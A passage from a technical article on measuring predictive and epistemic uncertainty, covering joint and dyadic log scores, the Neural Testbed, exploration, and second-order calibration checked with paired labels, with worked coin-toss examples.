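In Gopal's misspecified example, the shared θ gives any two predicted outcomes a covariance of 1. Each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is 1/2. The real outcomes have the same variance but no correlation.

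The divergence is easiest to calculate from the sum and the difference of the two outcomes, each divided by √2. These are independent of each other both in the model and in reality. Both really have a variance of 2, but the model gives the sum a variance of 3 and the difference a variance of 1. For a normal distribution with the correct mean, true variance v and stated variance s, the divergence is ½[v/s − 1 + log(s/v)]. This gives

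- sum: ½[2/3 − 1 + log(3/2)] = 0.036
- difference: ½[2 − 1 + log(1/2)] = 0.153

The total is 0.19 nats for a pair, compared with zero for one outcome. About 100 separate pairs are enough to measure this gap, because the log-score difference between this model and the truth has a standard deviation of about 0.75 per pair, so its average over 100 pairs has a standard error of about 0.07.

A single divergence above zero does not show that the hypothesis class is wrong, though. The next table compares this case with Gopal's false alarm, in which the truth is N(0.5, 1) and the class contains it:

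| Outcomes scored together | Divergence, truth N(0, 2) | Divergence, truth N(0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 1.9 |

The model in the misspecified case scores better on single outcomes and pairs, but worse on batches of four or more. This is because a joint log score is the sum of the log scores the model would get by predicting the outcomes one at a time and updating after each. When the class contains the truth, the updated predictions converge to it, and the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. In the misspecified case they converge to N(0, 1), and every further outcome adds about 0.15 nats to the divergence. Scoring long batches therefore shows what further training would do to a model, without training it.

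### Choose which inputs to score together

All the outcomes in the normal example depend directly on the same θ. With real inputs, knowing the outcome for one image may be almost no help in predicting the outcome for an unrelated image, in which case a joint score adds little to the single ones. Osband, Wen and colleagues use a bag of coins to explain this problem in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022). Each coin has its own unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The input is the coin, and the outcome is the result of the toss.

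Before any results are known, three different models of the tosses all give a 50% chance of heads on any single toss. The correct model gives each coin a separate unknown bias. The second treats every toss as fair and independent, so earlier results never change its forecast. The third assumes that all coins share one unknown bias, so heads on one coin raises its forecast of heads for every other coin.

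Suppose the bag has 1,000 coins and a test batch has ten tosses. The table shows the expected joint log score, where lower is better, for three ways of choosing the coins:

| Prediction | Ten random draws | One coin, ten times | Two coins, ten tosses in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unknown biases (correct) | 6.93 | 5.85 | 6.17 |
| All tosses fair and independent | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| One shared unknown bias | 7.45 | 5.85 | 6.67 |

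With ten random draws, the same coin is drawn twice in only about 4% of batches, so the correct prediction scores about 0.0025 nats better than one made without learning. Osband and colleagues prove that this gap is at most on the order of m³ divided by the number of coins. Larger batches would help, but with continuous inputs the batch size needed can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

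Tossing one coin ten times makes the dependence between tosses obvious, but it cannot reveal the assumption that different coins share a bias, because it involves only one coin. That prediction would not help someone choose the coin with the most heads.

The last column shows their solution, dyadic sampling, which is the only design that separates all three predictions. The evaluator draws two inputs at random and fills the batch by choosing one or the other at random each time. Repeating an input tests whether one outcome changes the model's prediction for the next outcome of that input. Including a second input tests whether the outcome also changes the prediction for the other input too much.

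The same pattern appears in logistic regression, where a weighted sum of the inputs determines the probability of each label. Osband and colleagues compared predictions from the correct distribution over weights with two alternatives that match them on each input taken alone. One treats labels as independent, and the other is correct for repeats of one input but adds false dependence between different inputs. With five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 random inputs did not separate the correct prediction from the independent one by a factor of two in divergence, but dyadic batches of ten did. Repeating a single input did not separate the correct prediction from the one with false dependence, as in the bag of coins.

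### Models that match on single predictions

These predictions were designed to agree on single outcomes. Trained networks can agree almost as closely. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, generated classification problems from random neural networks, so that they knew the true probabilities. Each problem had two input dimensions, two classes and between 1 and 1,000 training cases. They tuned seven methods and scored their predictions on random test inputs, singly and in batches of ten:

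| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Divergence, 1 outcome | Divergence, 10 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
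| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The ensemble with prior functions has the highest ECE in the table and the second-best joint score. An evaluator who chose by ECE would have picked the single network, which has no distribution over parameters. However, the tuning favored the divergences, and nobody tuned the methods for ECE.

The two ensembles differ only in that one uses prior functions, which make each member's output the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training cancels the random part where there are data, but the members' predictions still differ elsewhere. The members of an ordinary ensemble also start from different random weights, but their predictions may be too similar away from the data. The difference between the two ensembles was largest with little training data.

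MCMC, which draws parameter settings from an approximate posterior, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation. Bayes by Backprop also approximates a posterior, but its joint predictions were no better than the single network's, so we can infer little about a method's joint predictions from the fact that it is Bayesian.

With two input dimensions, ten random inputs often lie close enough together for their labels to be related, but with 100 dimensions they do not. Osband and colleagues found in 2022 that, with 100 dimensions, joint scores on random inputs distinguished the methods no better than scores of single predictions. Dyadic batches restored large differences between the methods, and the ranking was the same as in two dimensions. As the dimension grew, prior functions also kept their advantage on larger training sets.

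They then tested the seven methods on ten real datasets, including wine quality, credit risk, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. No method was significantly better than a single network on single predictions, but the dyadic scores differed widely. The methods' average dyadic scores on the synthetic problems and on the real datasets had a correlation of 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). This correlation is based on only seven methods, but it was also significant on each dataset separately except Iris, the smallest.

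The gap also appears in larger image classifiers. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues add a small network, the epinet, to a trained ImageNet classifier. The epinet takes a vector of random numbers as an extra input, and the variation in its output represents epistemic uncertainty. Adding the epinet barely changed the classifier's error rate or its log score on single images. On dyadic batches, the classifier with the epinet beat an ensemble of 100 classifiers while using fewer parameters than two of those classifiers.

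### Decisions that depend on several outcomes

Calibrated forecasts are safe to act on when the payoff depends on one outcome, but correct forecasts of each outcome can be useless when the payoff depends on several. Suppose two people label the drawing, and each is equally likely to say "rabbit" or "duck", but they are certain to agree. A player guesses each person's label and wins a prize if exactly one guess is right. Guessing "rabbit" for one person and "duck" for the other always wins. A forecaster who treats the labels as independent gives every pair of guesses a 50% chance of winning, and so has no reason to choose the winning pair. Osband and colleagues use a general version of this game to prove that perfect single predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

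Wen and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a service recommends two films to a new user and wants the user to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of user:

| Film | Type 1 enjoys it | Type 2 enjoys it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| D | 50% | 73% | 62% |

Choosing by the averages leads to C and D, and about 87% of users enjoy at least one of them. Nearly all users enjoy at least one of A and B, but a service that combined the averages as if they were independent would predict only 75%.

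Joint predictions matter most for exploration. Suppose a player can toss one of several coins each round and wants as many heads as possible over 100 rounds. All the coins are known to be fair except one, which is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. The best first move is to toss this odd coin. If it lands heads, the player keeps tossing it, and otherwise switches to a fair coin, for an average of about 75 heads. Tossing only fair coins gives an average of 50. Predictions for a single toss are 50% for every coin, so they cannot identify which coin to try first.

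Good joint predictions are also sufficient for good decisions. Wen and colleagues prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend on m outcomes, acting on a joint prediction of those outcomes instead of the ideal Bayesian prediction lowers expected payoff by at most √(2D), where D is the joint prediction's divergence from the ideal one. A divergence of 0.005 nats lowers expected payoff by at most 0.1 for any such decision.

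For repeated choices among K actions, they analyze a version of Thompson sampling. In each round, the player simulates m sets of outcomes from the joint prediction, infers one plausible set of success rates from them, and takes the action that is best under those rates. If the divergence never exceeds ε, the total expected loss over T rounds, compared with always taking the best action, is at most

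√(½ K T log K) + [K/√(2m) + √(2ε)] T

The first term becomes negligible per round as T grows, but the bracketed loss can persist in every round. With ten actions, m = 10,000 and ε = 0.005, it is 0.17 per round. The theorem shows that accurate joint predictions are enough for good exploration, but the bound is loose unless the predictions are accurate over very long batches.

They also prove that if a forecaster judged only on single predictions learns as it goes and keeps only a summary of old data, the summary must retain nearly all the data's information about future outcomes jointly. Otherwise, its later single predictions will be worse.

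The Neural Testbed experiments support the link to exploration. The researchers used six of the methods to choose among 1,000 actions for 50,000 rounds, leaving out MCMC because it required too much computation. Methods with better joint scores lost significantly less reward, while scores on single predictions had no significant correlation with the losses.

Chaoqi Wang, Shengyang Sun and Roger Grosse were more skeptical in 2021, arguing that single-outcome scores almost entirely determine joint log scores in practice. They proposed measuring predicted correlations in regression problems instead. The bag of coins suggests how both sides can be right. When inputs are chosen at random, joint log scores often add almost nothing to single-outcome scores, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal.

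### What a dyadic score can miss

A model can predict every pair of inputs correctly and still mispredict three together. Suppose three coins each land the same way on every toss. The first two are equally likely to be heads or tails, independently, and the third is heads exactly when the first two differ. A model that treats the three coins as independent of each other is right about any two of them, so its dyadic score is perfect. But for one toss of each coin, it gives each of the four possible results a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/4, a divergence of 0.69 nats. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that such models exist. They argue that pairs are enough for most problems, and show that this is true for Gaussian processes, whose means and covariances determine the full joint distribution.

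A model could also score well on exact repeats by matching duplicate images and giving them the same label, without learning how similar images are related. Osband and colleagues therefore cropped and flipped each copy differently in their ImageNet tests. All the methods then scored worse, but their ranking did not change.

A more serious problem is that most datasets have only one label per image, so a dyadic batch that repeats an image also repeats its label. If half of people would call a drawing a rabbit, the correct probability that five independent labels are all "rabbit" is 1/32. A model that wrongly predicts that everyone will agree gives 1/2, and it scores better because copied labels always agree. This matters little for clear photographs, where people nearly always agree, but it makes the test unsuitable for ambiguous inputs unless the evaluator has independent labels for each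 one.

The computation required limits the batch size. For most models, the evaluator must estimate the integral over θ by averaging random draws, and the Testbed uses 1,000. In a long batch, only a few rare draws give the observed combination much probability, so the number needed can grow exponentially with the batch size. The joint score also improves whenever the single predictions do, even if the model treats outcomes as independent. Evaluators should therefore report both the joint score and the score for single predictions, as well as the batch size and how they chose the inputs.

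### Joint predictions from large models

Language model researchers have a new use for joint scores, choosing which questions to ask people. Developers train a reward model on human choices between two responses, then use it to steer a language model toward responses that people prefer. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built reward models on Google's Gemini Nano and trained them on 40,000 simulated choices. An ensemble of ten small networks had a similar log score to a single network on single choices, but a much better dyadic score. The researchers also used the dyadic score to set the learning rate.

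The best method drew two members of the ensemble and asked about the response that each ranked highest. It needed about a tenth as many questions to match the quality that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000. It also did much better than the best method based on a single reward network. A larger reward model built on Gemini Pro simulated all the human choices, so the results may not carry over fully to real people.

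In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. They selected the pair of responses for which 100 ensemble members disagreed most about the probability of each choice. The variance among members is the covariance that the ensemble predicts between two people's answers, so selecting by it uses a joint prediction. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, the method matched standard training on 200,000. Some of that gain came from updating the language model continually, which also helped without the ensemble. The paper reports no joint score, so its result supports exploring with uncertainty estimates but does not test whether a joint score would have identified the best estimates.

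Another option is to use models that generate outcomes one after another, like those in Jesson and colleagues' check. Their joint log score is the sum of the log scores for each outcome in the sequence. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) proposes using such sequences to study epistemic uncertainty in models that learn from examples in their prompts. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) compares these multi-step predictions with single-step ones. On synthetic data, the multi-step predictions had better joint log scores. They were also up to 60% more efficient in exploration problems, and needed as little as a tenth of the data when the model chose which cases to label.

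## Collect repeated answers to test claims about epistemic uncertainty

Joint scores compare one model with another, but they do not show how far a model's forecasts are from the true probabilities. An evaluator can measure that distance by collecting two or more independent labels for each input, for example by asking two doctors to read the same scan.

### What a second label adds

Suppose half the coins in a large bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half land heads 10% of the time. A model cannot tell them apart, so it forecasts 50% for every coin. If someone tosses each coin once, half of the tosses land heads, just as they would with a bag of fair coins. Tossing each coin twice reveals the difference:

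| Two tosses of the same coin | Fair coins | 90% and 10% coins |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 41% |
| One head and one tail | 50% | 18% |
| Two tails | 25% | 41% |

For the biased coins, the chance of two heads is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for fair coins. The excess of 0.16 is the variance of the true probabilities, because each is 0.4 from the average of 0.5.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version. A model reads X-rays and forecasts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Two doctors would disagree about half of the X-rays with this forecast if all were ambiguous, but about almost none if half clearly showed that a cast was needed and the other half clearly showed that it was not.

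Collecting more scans with one opinion each does not solve the problem. As in the earlier example with forecasts near 50%, a single random draw could have fixed each input's label in advance, which would make every true probability 0 or 1. If no input appeared twice, the data would look the same as if the labels had not been fixed. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 proof by Rina Foygel Barber that single labels cannot in general show how close a model is to the true probabilities. An evaluator could assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities, but the conclusion would then depend on that assumption.

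### Measure the squared error with pairs

Let p be the forecast for an input, p\* its true probability, and y₁ and y₂ two independent labels. Each label's error, y − p, has an expected value of p\* − p. The expected product of two independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so

average of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) = average of (p\* − p)²

For the biased coins and a forecast of 0.5, the product is +0.25 when the tosses match and −0.25 when they differ. Its average is 0.82 × 0.25 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.16. One hundred coins are enough to estimate this average with a standard error of about 0.02.

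RankECE, described earlier, multiplies the errors of two different inputs with nearly the same forecast, so it measures only the calibration loss. Multiplying the errors from two labels for the same input measures the full squared error, including the part that cancels among inputs with the same forecast.

Pairs of labels can also be used to estimate the randomness that remains. Two labels for the same input disagree with probability 2p\*(1 − p\*), so half the overall disagreement rate estimates the irreducible part of the Brier score. For the biased coins, that part is 0.09.

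These calculations require independent labels. Suppose all the coins are fair, but in 64% of cases an assistant copies the first result instead of tossing the coin again. Two heads then occur 41% of the time, and the coins appear biased. Annotators who discuss their answers could cause the same problem.

With human labels, p\* is the share of annotators who would give a particular answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is correct. If every doctor misreads a scan in the same way, a model that predicts their answer has no measured error.

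### Second-order calibration

Johnson and colleagues use pairs of answers to test a model that estimates its own uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, the model outputs a forecast p and a variance v. It is second-order calibrated if, among all inputs with the same p and v, the true probabilities have mean p and variance v. For the biased coins, a model that cannot tell them apart should output p = 0.5 and v = 0.16.

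This is equivalent to ordinary calibration for pairs of labels. Both labels for an input are positive with probability p\*², and the average of a squared quantity is its average squared plus its variance. A second-order calibrated model therefore implies these probabilities:

- both positive: p² + v
- positive then negative, or the reverse: p(1 − p) − v each
- both negative: (1 − p)² + v

Conversely, a calibrated prediction for pairs determines the correct p and v. With more than two classes, a covariance matrix replaces v.

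The equivalence suggests training the model on two labels for each input, using the log score, so that it learns to predict both. This can work even if the model cannot represent the true process. The earlier model that gave one forecast for true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 ended up with no epistemic uncertainty. A model that also ignored the input but predicted pairs would learn that both labels are positive 41% of the time, which implies a variance of 0.16.

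Second-order calibration concerns frequencies over many inputs, so it is a poor test of uncertainty about a single unknown that all the inputs share. A forecaster who knows nothing about a coin's bias can reasonably state a variance of 1/12 for it. But if every test case is a toss of that coin, the true probability never varies, so she fails the test whatever the bias is. The correct model in Gopal's example has a non-zero calibration error for the same reason.

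### Let the model "cheat"

Johnson and colleagues explain their method by comparing a model to a student who may look at someone else's answer. Seeing an answer helps only if the student does not already know what answers to expect. For a label y, the model's variance is

v = P(y) × [P(y again | y) − P(y)]

When a coin from the mixed bag lands heads once, the chance that the same coin lands heads again rises from 50% to 82%, so v = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16.

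If the model is second-order calibrated, then for at least 95% of the inputs to which it assigns variance v, the true probability is within √(v/0.05) of its forecast. A variance of 0.0005 gives a margin of 0.1. A variance of 0.16 gives a margin above 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

For open-ended answers, they use the ratio C = P(y)/P(y again | y). Suppose a model cannot tell apart two equally common questions about the digits of π. The correct process answers "That is 7" to one of them 40% of the time and never gives that answer to the other. The model gives the answer a probability of 20%, which rises to 40% after it has seen the answer once, so C is 0.5. Because the model gives this answer equally often to both questions, the answer is wrong half the time.

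If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that the true process would never give is at most 1 minus the average of C. A system that answers only when 1 − C is below 5% therefore keeps this share below 5%. The true share can be far below the bound. For heads in the mixed bag, C is 0.61, so the bound is 39%, but the true share is zero because every coin there can land heads.

### Results on images and synthetic text

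Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labeled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They first trained the models on other images with three labels each, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and tuning and half for testing. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels at the center of the images. The table compares each method's average stated variance with its actual squared error, summed over the classes. The epinet is the add-on network from the joint-score experiments, and SNGP is a network that approximates a Gaussian process:

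| Method | Stated variance | Squared error | Stated variance, harder version | Squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's squared error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its stated variance did not change and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03. An evaluator who looked only at those two figures would have missed the increase in error. The epinet, which did well on joint scores, also understated its error on both versions.

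Errors can cancel out in an average, so the researchers also measured the gap between predicted variance and squared error within groups of similar predictions. SNGP trained on pairs had the smallest gap on both versions, 0.009 and 0.011, compared with 0.039 and 0.134 for the ensemble. The other methods trained on the same labels but treated each one as a separate case. Some pair-trained models predicted negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

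In a second experiment, they trained a small language model from scratch to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were true statements chosen at random, such as the digit itself, its spelling or whether it is even. They then sampled 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false answers was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. For some answers, however, C was above 1, which cannot happen in a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000. This tended to happen when the sampled answer was malformed. They therefore filtered answers by how far C was from 1 in either direction. For the same number of answers kept, the share of false ones was similar to or lower than when they filtered by the model's probabilities or by agreement among repeated answers.

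Results on real text could be worse, because predicting pairs of long answers is much harder than predicting pairs of image labels.

### Check the stated variance on new data

An evaluator need not trust that pair training worked. Johnson and colleagues give a method for checking any model's stated variance on held-out inputs with two labels each:

1. For each input, multiply the two errors, y₁ − p and y₂ − p, and divide the product by the stated variance. Replace very small variances with a fixed minimum.
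2. Average the results. If the stated variances are right and above the minimum, the average is close to 1. If a model states a variance of 0.05 for the biased coins, the average is about 3.2.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average, and multiply all the stated variances by it.

For a randomly chosen input, the true probability is then within √(v/0.05) of the forecast with a probability of at least 95%, where v is the adjusted variance. This requires no assumptions about the true process or the model, but it can fail in the unlikely case that the confidence limit is too low. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, and the margin is wide, at about 4.5 standard deviations on each side.

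An average near 1 can also hide variances that are too high for some inputs and too low for others. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, define an error that detects this. Among inputs with the same p and v, let c be the frequency of the event and q the frequency of two positive labels. The second-order calibration error is

average of |c − p| + average of |q − (p² + v)|

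A model that forecasts 0.5 with a variance of zero for the biased coins has an error of |0.5 − 0.5| + |0.41 − 0.25| = 0.16.

Like ordinary calibration error, this quantity can be impossible to estimate if c and q vary erratically with the model's outputs. Ciosek and colleagues solve the problem by adding a little random noise to p and v. This makes c and q vary smoothly, so polynomials can approximate them well. With n inputs, the estimation error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√n, and they prove that no method can beat that rate. The guarantee covers only the noisy outputs, so a user must deploy those.

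The fitted curves can also correct a model, by replacing p with c and v with q − c². In one simulation, the researchers trained 20 networks on only 24 cases, so the networks' disagreement was almost unrelated to the true variance (correlation 0.10). Correcting the disagreement with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

Another simulation illustrates why the size of the variances matters as well as their ranking. A clinic had to decide which borderline patients to refer to a panel of specialists. The uncorrected variances ranked the patients correctly but were too small, so once the clinic required a modest expected benefit for each referral, it stopped referring the group that would have benefited.

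The researchers also used real labels from 300 items, each judged by 20 crowd workers. The task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. Using their correction, they found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 30.9 when they corrected only the forecast and 49.8 for the best possible choice of items. However, they had used artificial model scores designed to make ordinary recalibration fail, so the gain on a real model's scores could be much smaller.

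### Why two labels may not be enough

Two labels per input determine only the average and variance of the true probabilities. Suppose the 90% and 10% coins are in one bag, and in another bag 32% of the coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and 36% are fair. Both bags have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so two tosses of a coin have the same distribution in each. Three tosses don't distinguish the bags either, because both are symmetric around 50%. With four tosses, two heads and two tails occur 4.9% of the time in the first bag and 13.5% of the time in the second.

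The difference matters when uncertainty is split using entropy. Half the disagreement rate is 0.09 in both bags, but the average entropy of a toss is 0.33 nats in the bag of 90% and 10% coins and 0.25 nats in the other. Two labels are therefore enough to find the aleatoric part with the variance split, but not with the entropy split.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalize second-order calibration to cover such cases. Their models predict a distribution over the possible values of p\*. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among inputs with the same prediction, the true probabilities have that distribution. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true value for those inputs, whether or not the hypothesis class contains the true process. But a model can estimate aleatoric uncertainty accurately and still make inaccurate forecasts. For example, if every image has one certain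 label and a model is always certain of a wrong one, its estimate of zero aleatoric uncertainty is correct.

Nobody observes p\*, the true distribution of labels for an input, so researchers test the distribution of k labels for the same input, called a k-snapshot. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is second-order calibration. As k grows, the snapshots approach the true distribution, but the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k.

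The number of possible snapshots also grows quickly with the number of classes. Suppose an evaluator wants to learn the distribution of snapshots within one group of inputs to an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Under the paper's bound, about 1,000 inputs are enough with two labels per input for a yes-or-no event. With ten classes, about 8,200 inputs are enough for two labels per input, and about 12.8 million for ten. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

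They tried this on CIFAR-10H with an ordinary image classifier. They sorted images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, then used half of the images to record the mix of human labels in each group. On the other half, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image, with a clear gain beyond two. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to aleatoric were mostly easy for people but unusual, such as objects seen from odd angles. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mainly blurry or ambiguous.

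Repeated labels are easy to get from crowd workers or from a large model used to train a smaller one, but impossible to get for many medical outcomes, which happen only once per patient.

### Test a set of probabilities with single labels

When each input has only one label, an evaluator can still test a weaker claim about an ensemble. The members' predictions for an input define a set of probabilities, made up of all their weighted averages. The set is valid if it contains the true probability for every input. Single labels cannot confirm that the set is valid, but if it is, some weighted average of the members must be calibrated. If a test finds no calibrated average, the set is invalid.

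*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* tests this with one set of weights for all inputs:

1. Choose weights at random, simulate labels from the resulting average and calculate its calibration error. Repeat many times.
2. Search for the weights that give the lowest calibration error on the real labels.
3. Reject the ensemble if this lowest error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

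Using this test, the paper found that ensembles of deep networks were often not calibrated. But the search in step 2 can fit chance patterns in the test data, which makes the ensemble look better than it is. Choosing weights at random also favors averages near the middle of the set.

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* changes both steps. It trains a neural network on separate data to choose weights for each input, using the Brier score plus a small penalty for calibration error. It then applies consistency resampling to the resulting forecasts on the test data.

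In simulations with 400 test cases, the older test rejected valid sets much less often than its stated rate and missed more invalid sets than the new test did. The new test rejected valid sets at about the stated rate, though sometimes slightly more often. It was reliable with three of the four calibration measures tried.

On CIFAR-10, the new test did not reject any of three ensembles built on ResNet-18, a standard image network, under either of the two reported measures. One of these ensembles, which used dropout, was only 51% accurate, so passing the test does not show that a model predicts well. The plain average of each ensemble's members also passed.

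A pass also reveals little about the true probabilities. Suppose an ensemble's two members forecast 0.4 and 0.6 for every coin in the bag of 90% and 10% coins. Their average is 0.5, which is calibrated, so the ensemble passes even though neither true probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. Tossing each coin twice would reveal this. If every true probability were in that range, the two tosses would match at most 52% of the time, but they match 82% of the time.

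An ensemble can also pass the test by being vague, like the earlier model with the settings "always heads" and "always tails". A report of the test result should therefore include the width of the set.

### A definition that leaves the spread free

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion, epistemic calibration, that needs only one label per input. It groups inputs by the full distribution of predictions across an ensemble's members or a model's parameter settings, rather than by the average prediction. In each group, the frequency of the event must equal the average prediction.

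Hoarau presents this as a test of whether a model's stated epistemic uncertainty is right, because it is equivalent to the following condition. Let c be the frequency of the event in a group, m the average prediction and v the variance of the predictions φ. Then

average of (c − φ)² = v

But the left side always equals (c − m)² + v. The variance cancels, leaving c = m, so the condition holds for any v as long as the average is right.

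Suppose half the labels are positive. One model is certain that the probability is 0.5, so its variance is 0. Another spreads its predictions evenly from 0 to 1, so its variance is 1/12. Both satisfy the definition exactly, whether the labels come from fair coins or from the 90% and 10% coins, so the definition does not test the size of the spread. Pairs of labels can test it, because the first model implies that both labels are positive 25% of the time and the second implies 33%. The first model's figure is correct for the fair coins, but neither figure is correct for the biased ones.

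The criterion is still stricter than ordinary calibration. For example, a model might forecast 70% for two equally large groups, with a small spread among its members' predictions in one group and a large spread in the other. If the event occurs in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, the model is calibrated overall but fails Hoarau's test. In effect, the test is multicalibration with groups defined by the members' predictions. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, the spread adds no information about a single outcome beyond the average prediction.

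To measure violations, Hoarau sorts inputs into clusters with similar predictions and averages the absolute gap between the two sides of the equation. If every input in a cluster had identical predictions, the result would be the average of (c − m)². In practice, predictions within a cluster differ, which can create error. Suppose two members forecast 0.4 and 0.6 for one input and 0.6 and 0.4 for another, and the event has a 50% probability for each input. If both inputs fall in one cluster, each member's average is 0.5 and the left side is zero. The average stated variance is 0.01, so the measured error is 0.01 even though the model meets the definition.

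This may have affected Hoarau's experiments, which compared nine methods on CIFAR-10, converted into ten yes-or-no tasks. Among the methods that the criterion was designed for, random forests did worst, with an error of about 0.04, while most neural-network methods scored 0.01 or less. If the clusters were perfectly uniform, an error of 0.04 would mean a typical gap of 0.2 between forecast and frequency. The forests' ordinary calibration error was at most 0.04, though larger gaps could have canceled out in that measure. But each forest had 100 trees, and Hoarau sorted their joint predictions into only 100 clusters, so much of the error may come from the clustering.

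## Test whether the uncertainty is useful: scores, abstention and unfamiliar inputs

One label per case is enough to test whether a model's uncertainty helps people choose between models, hand difficult cases to a person, set a safety margin or notice that conditions have changed. These tests bear on different claims among the original four: that stated probabilities match frequencies, that they are right for each input, that the uncertainty tracks avoidable error, and that the model can represent the true process.

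### Scores average over many decisions

Suppose two models give the same answers to a set of multiple-choice questions but assign different probabilities of being right. The first always gives 70%. The second gives 95% on half of the questions and 45% on the rest. Both are calibrated, and 70% of the answers are correct. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.148, and their expected log scores are 0.61 and 0.44, where lower is better. The second model does better because, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes, these scores reward sharpness as well as calibration.

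When two models forecast the same events, the irreducible part of the Brier score is the same for both, so the difference between their expected scores equals the difference between their average squared distances from the true probabilities. The score can therefore rank models by how close their forecasts are, on average, to the true probability for each input, but it cannot show how close the better model comes. For example, the first model's score of 0.21 is the best possible if every answer has a 70% chance of being right. If half the answers have a 95% chance and the other half have a 45% chance, 0.0625 of that score is avoidable grouping loss.

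A score also implies a view about which decisions matter. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, build on a known result about doctors who treat a patient whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold c. That threshold is best if a needless treatment costs c and a missed case costs 1 − c. For a sick patient with a forecast of p, the doctor misses the case at every threshold above p. Adding up the cost over all thresholds and doubling it gives

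2 ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

which is the patient's Brier score. The same calculation for a healthy patient gives p². The Brier score thus gives every threshold equal weight. The log score weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)), which emphasizes decisions where one of the two mistakes costs almost nothing. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%.

No weighting of thresholds reproduces the ECE's ranking, because changing one patient's forecast affects the ECE by an amount that depends on the other forecasts in the bin. In these decisions, the effect of that change depends only on the patient.

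Even a proper score can favor the wrong model for a particular use. Take four equally large groups of patients:

| True risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% |

Both models are calibrated, and model B has the better Brier and log scores. But if missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating needlessly, the threshold for treatment is 10%. A doctor who follows model B then treats everyone, while one who follows model A correctly leaves the first group untreated. Schneider and colleagues recommend weighting each threshold by how likely it is to apply in the intended use. In their benchmarks and case studies, scores weighted this way consistently tracked the value of the resulting decisions, and conventional metrics did not.

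### Answer only the more confident cases

A model can also hand its least confident cases to a person. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces this idea, called selective classification, to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The evaluator lets the model answer only the cases above a confidence cutoff, then records the share answered and the error rate among those answers. Repeating this at different cutoffs produces a risk-coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the share of cases answered, not the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval.

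For the two models that answer multiple-choice questions, the curve has these points:

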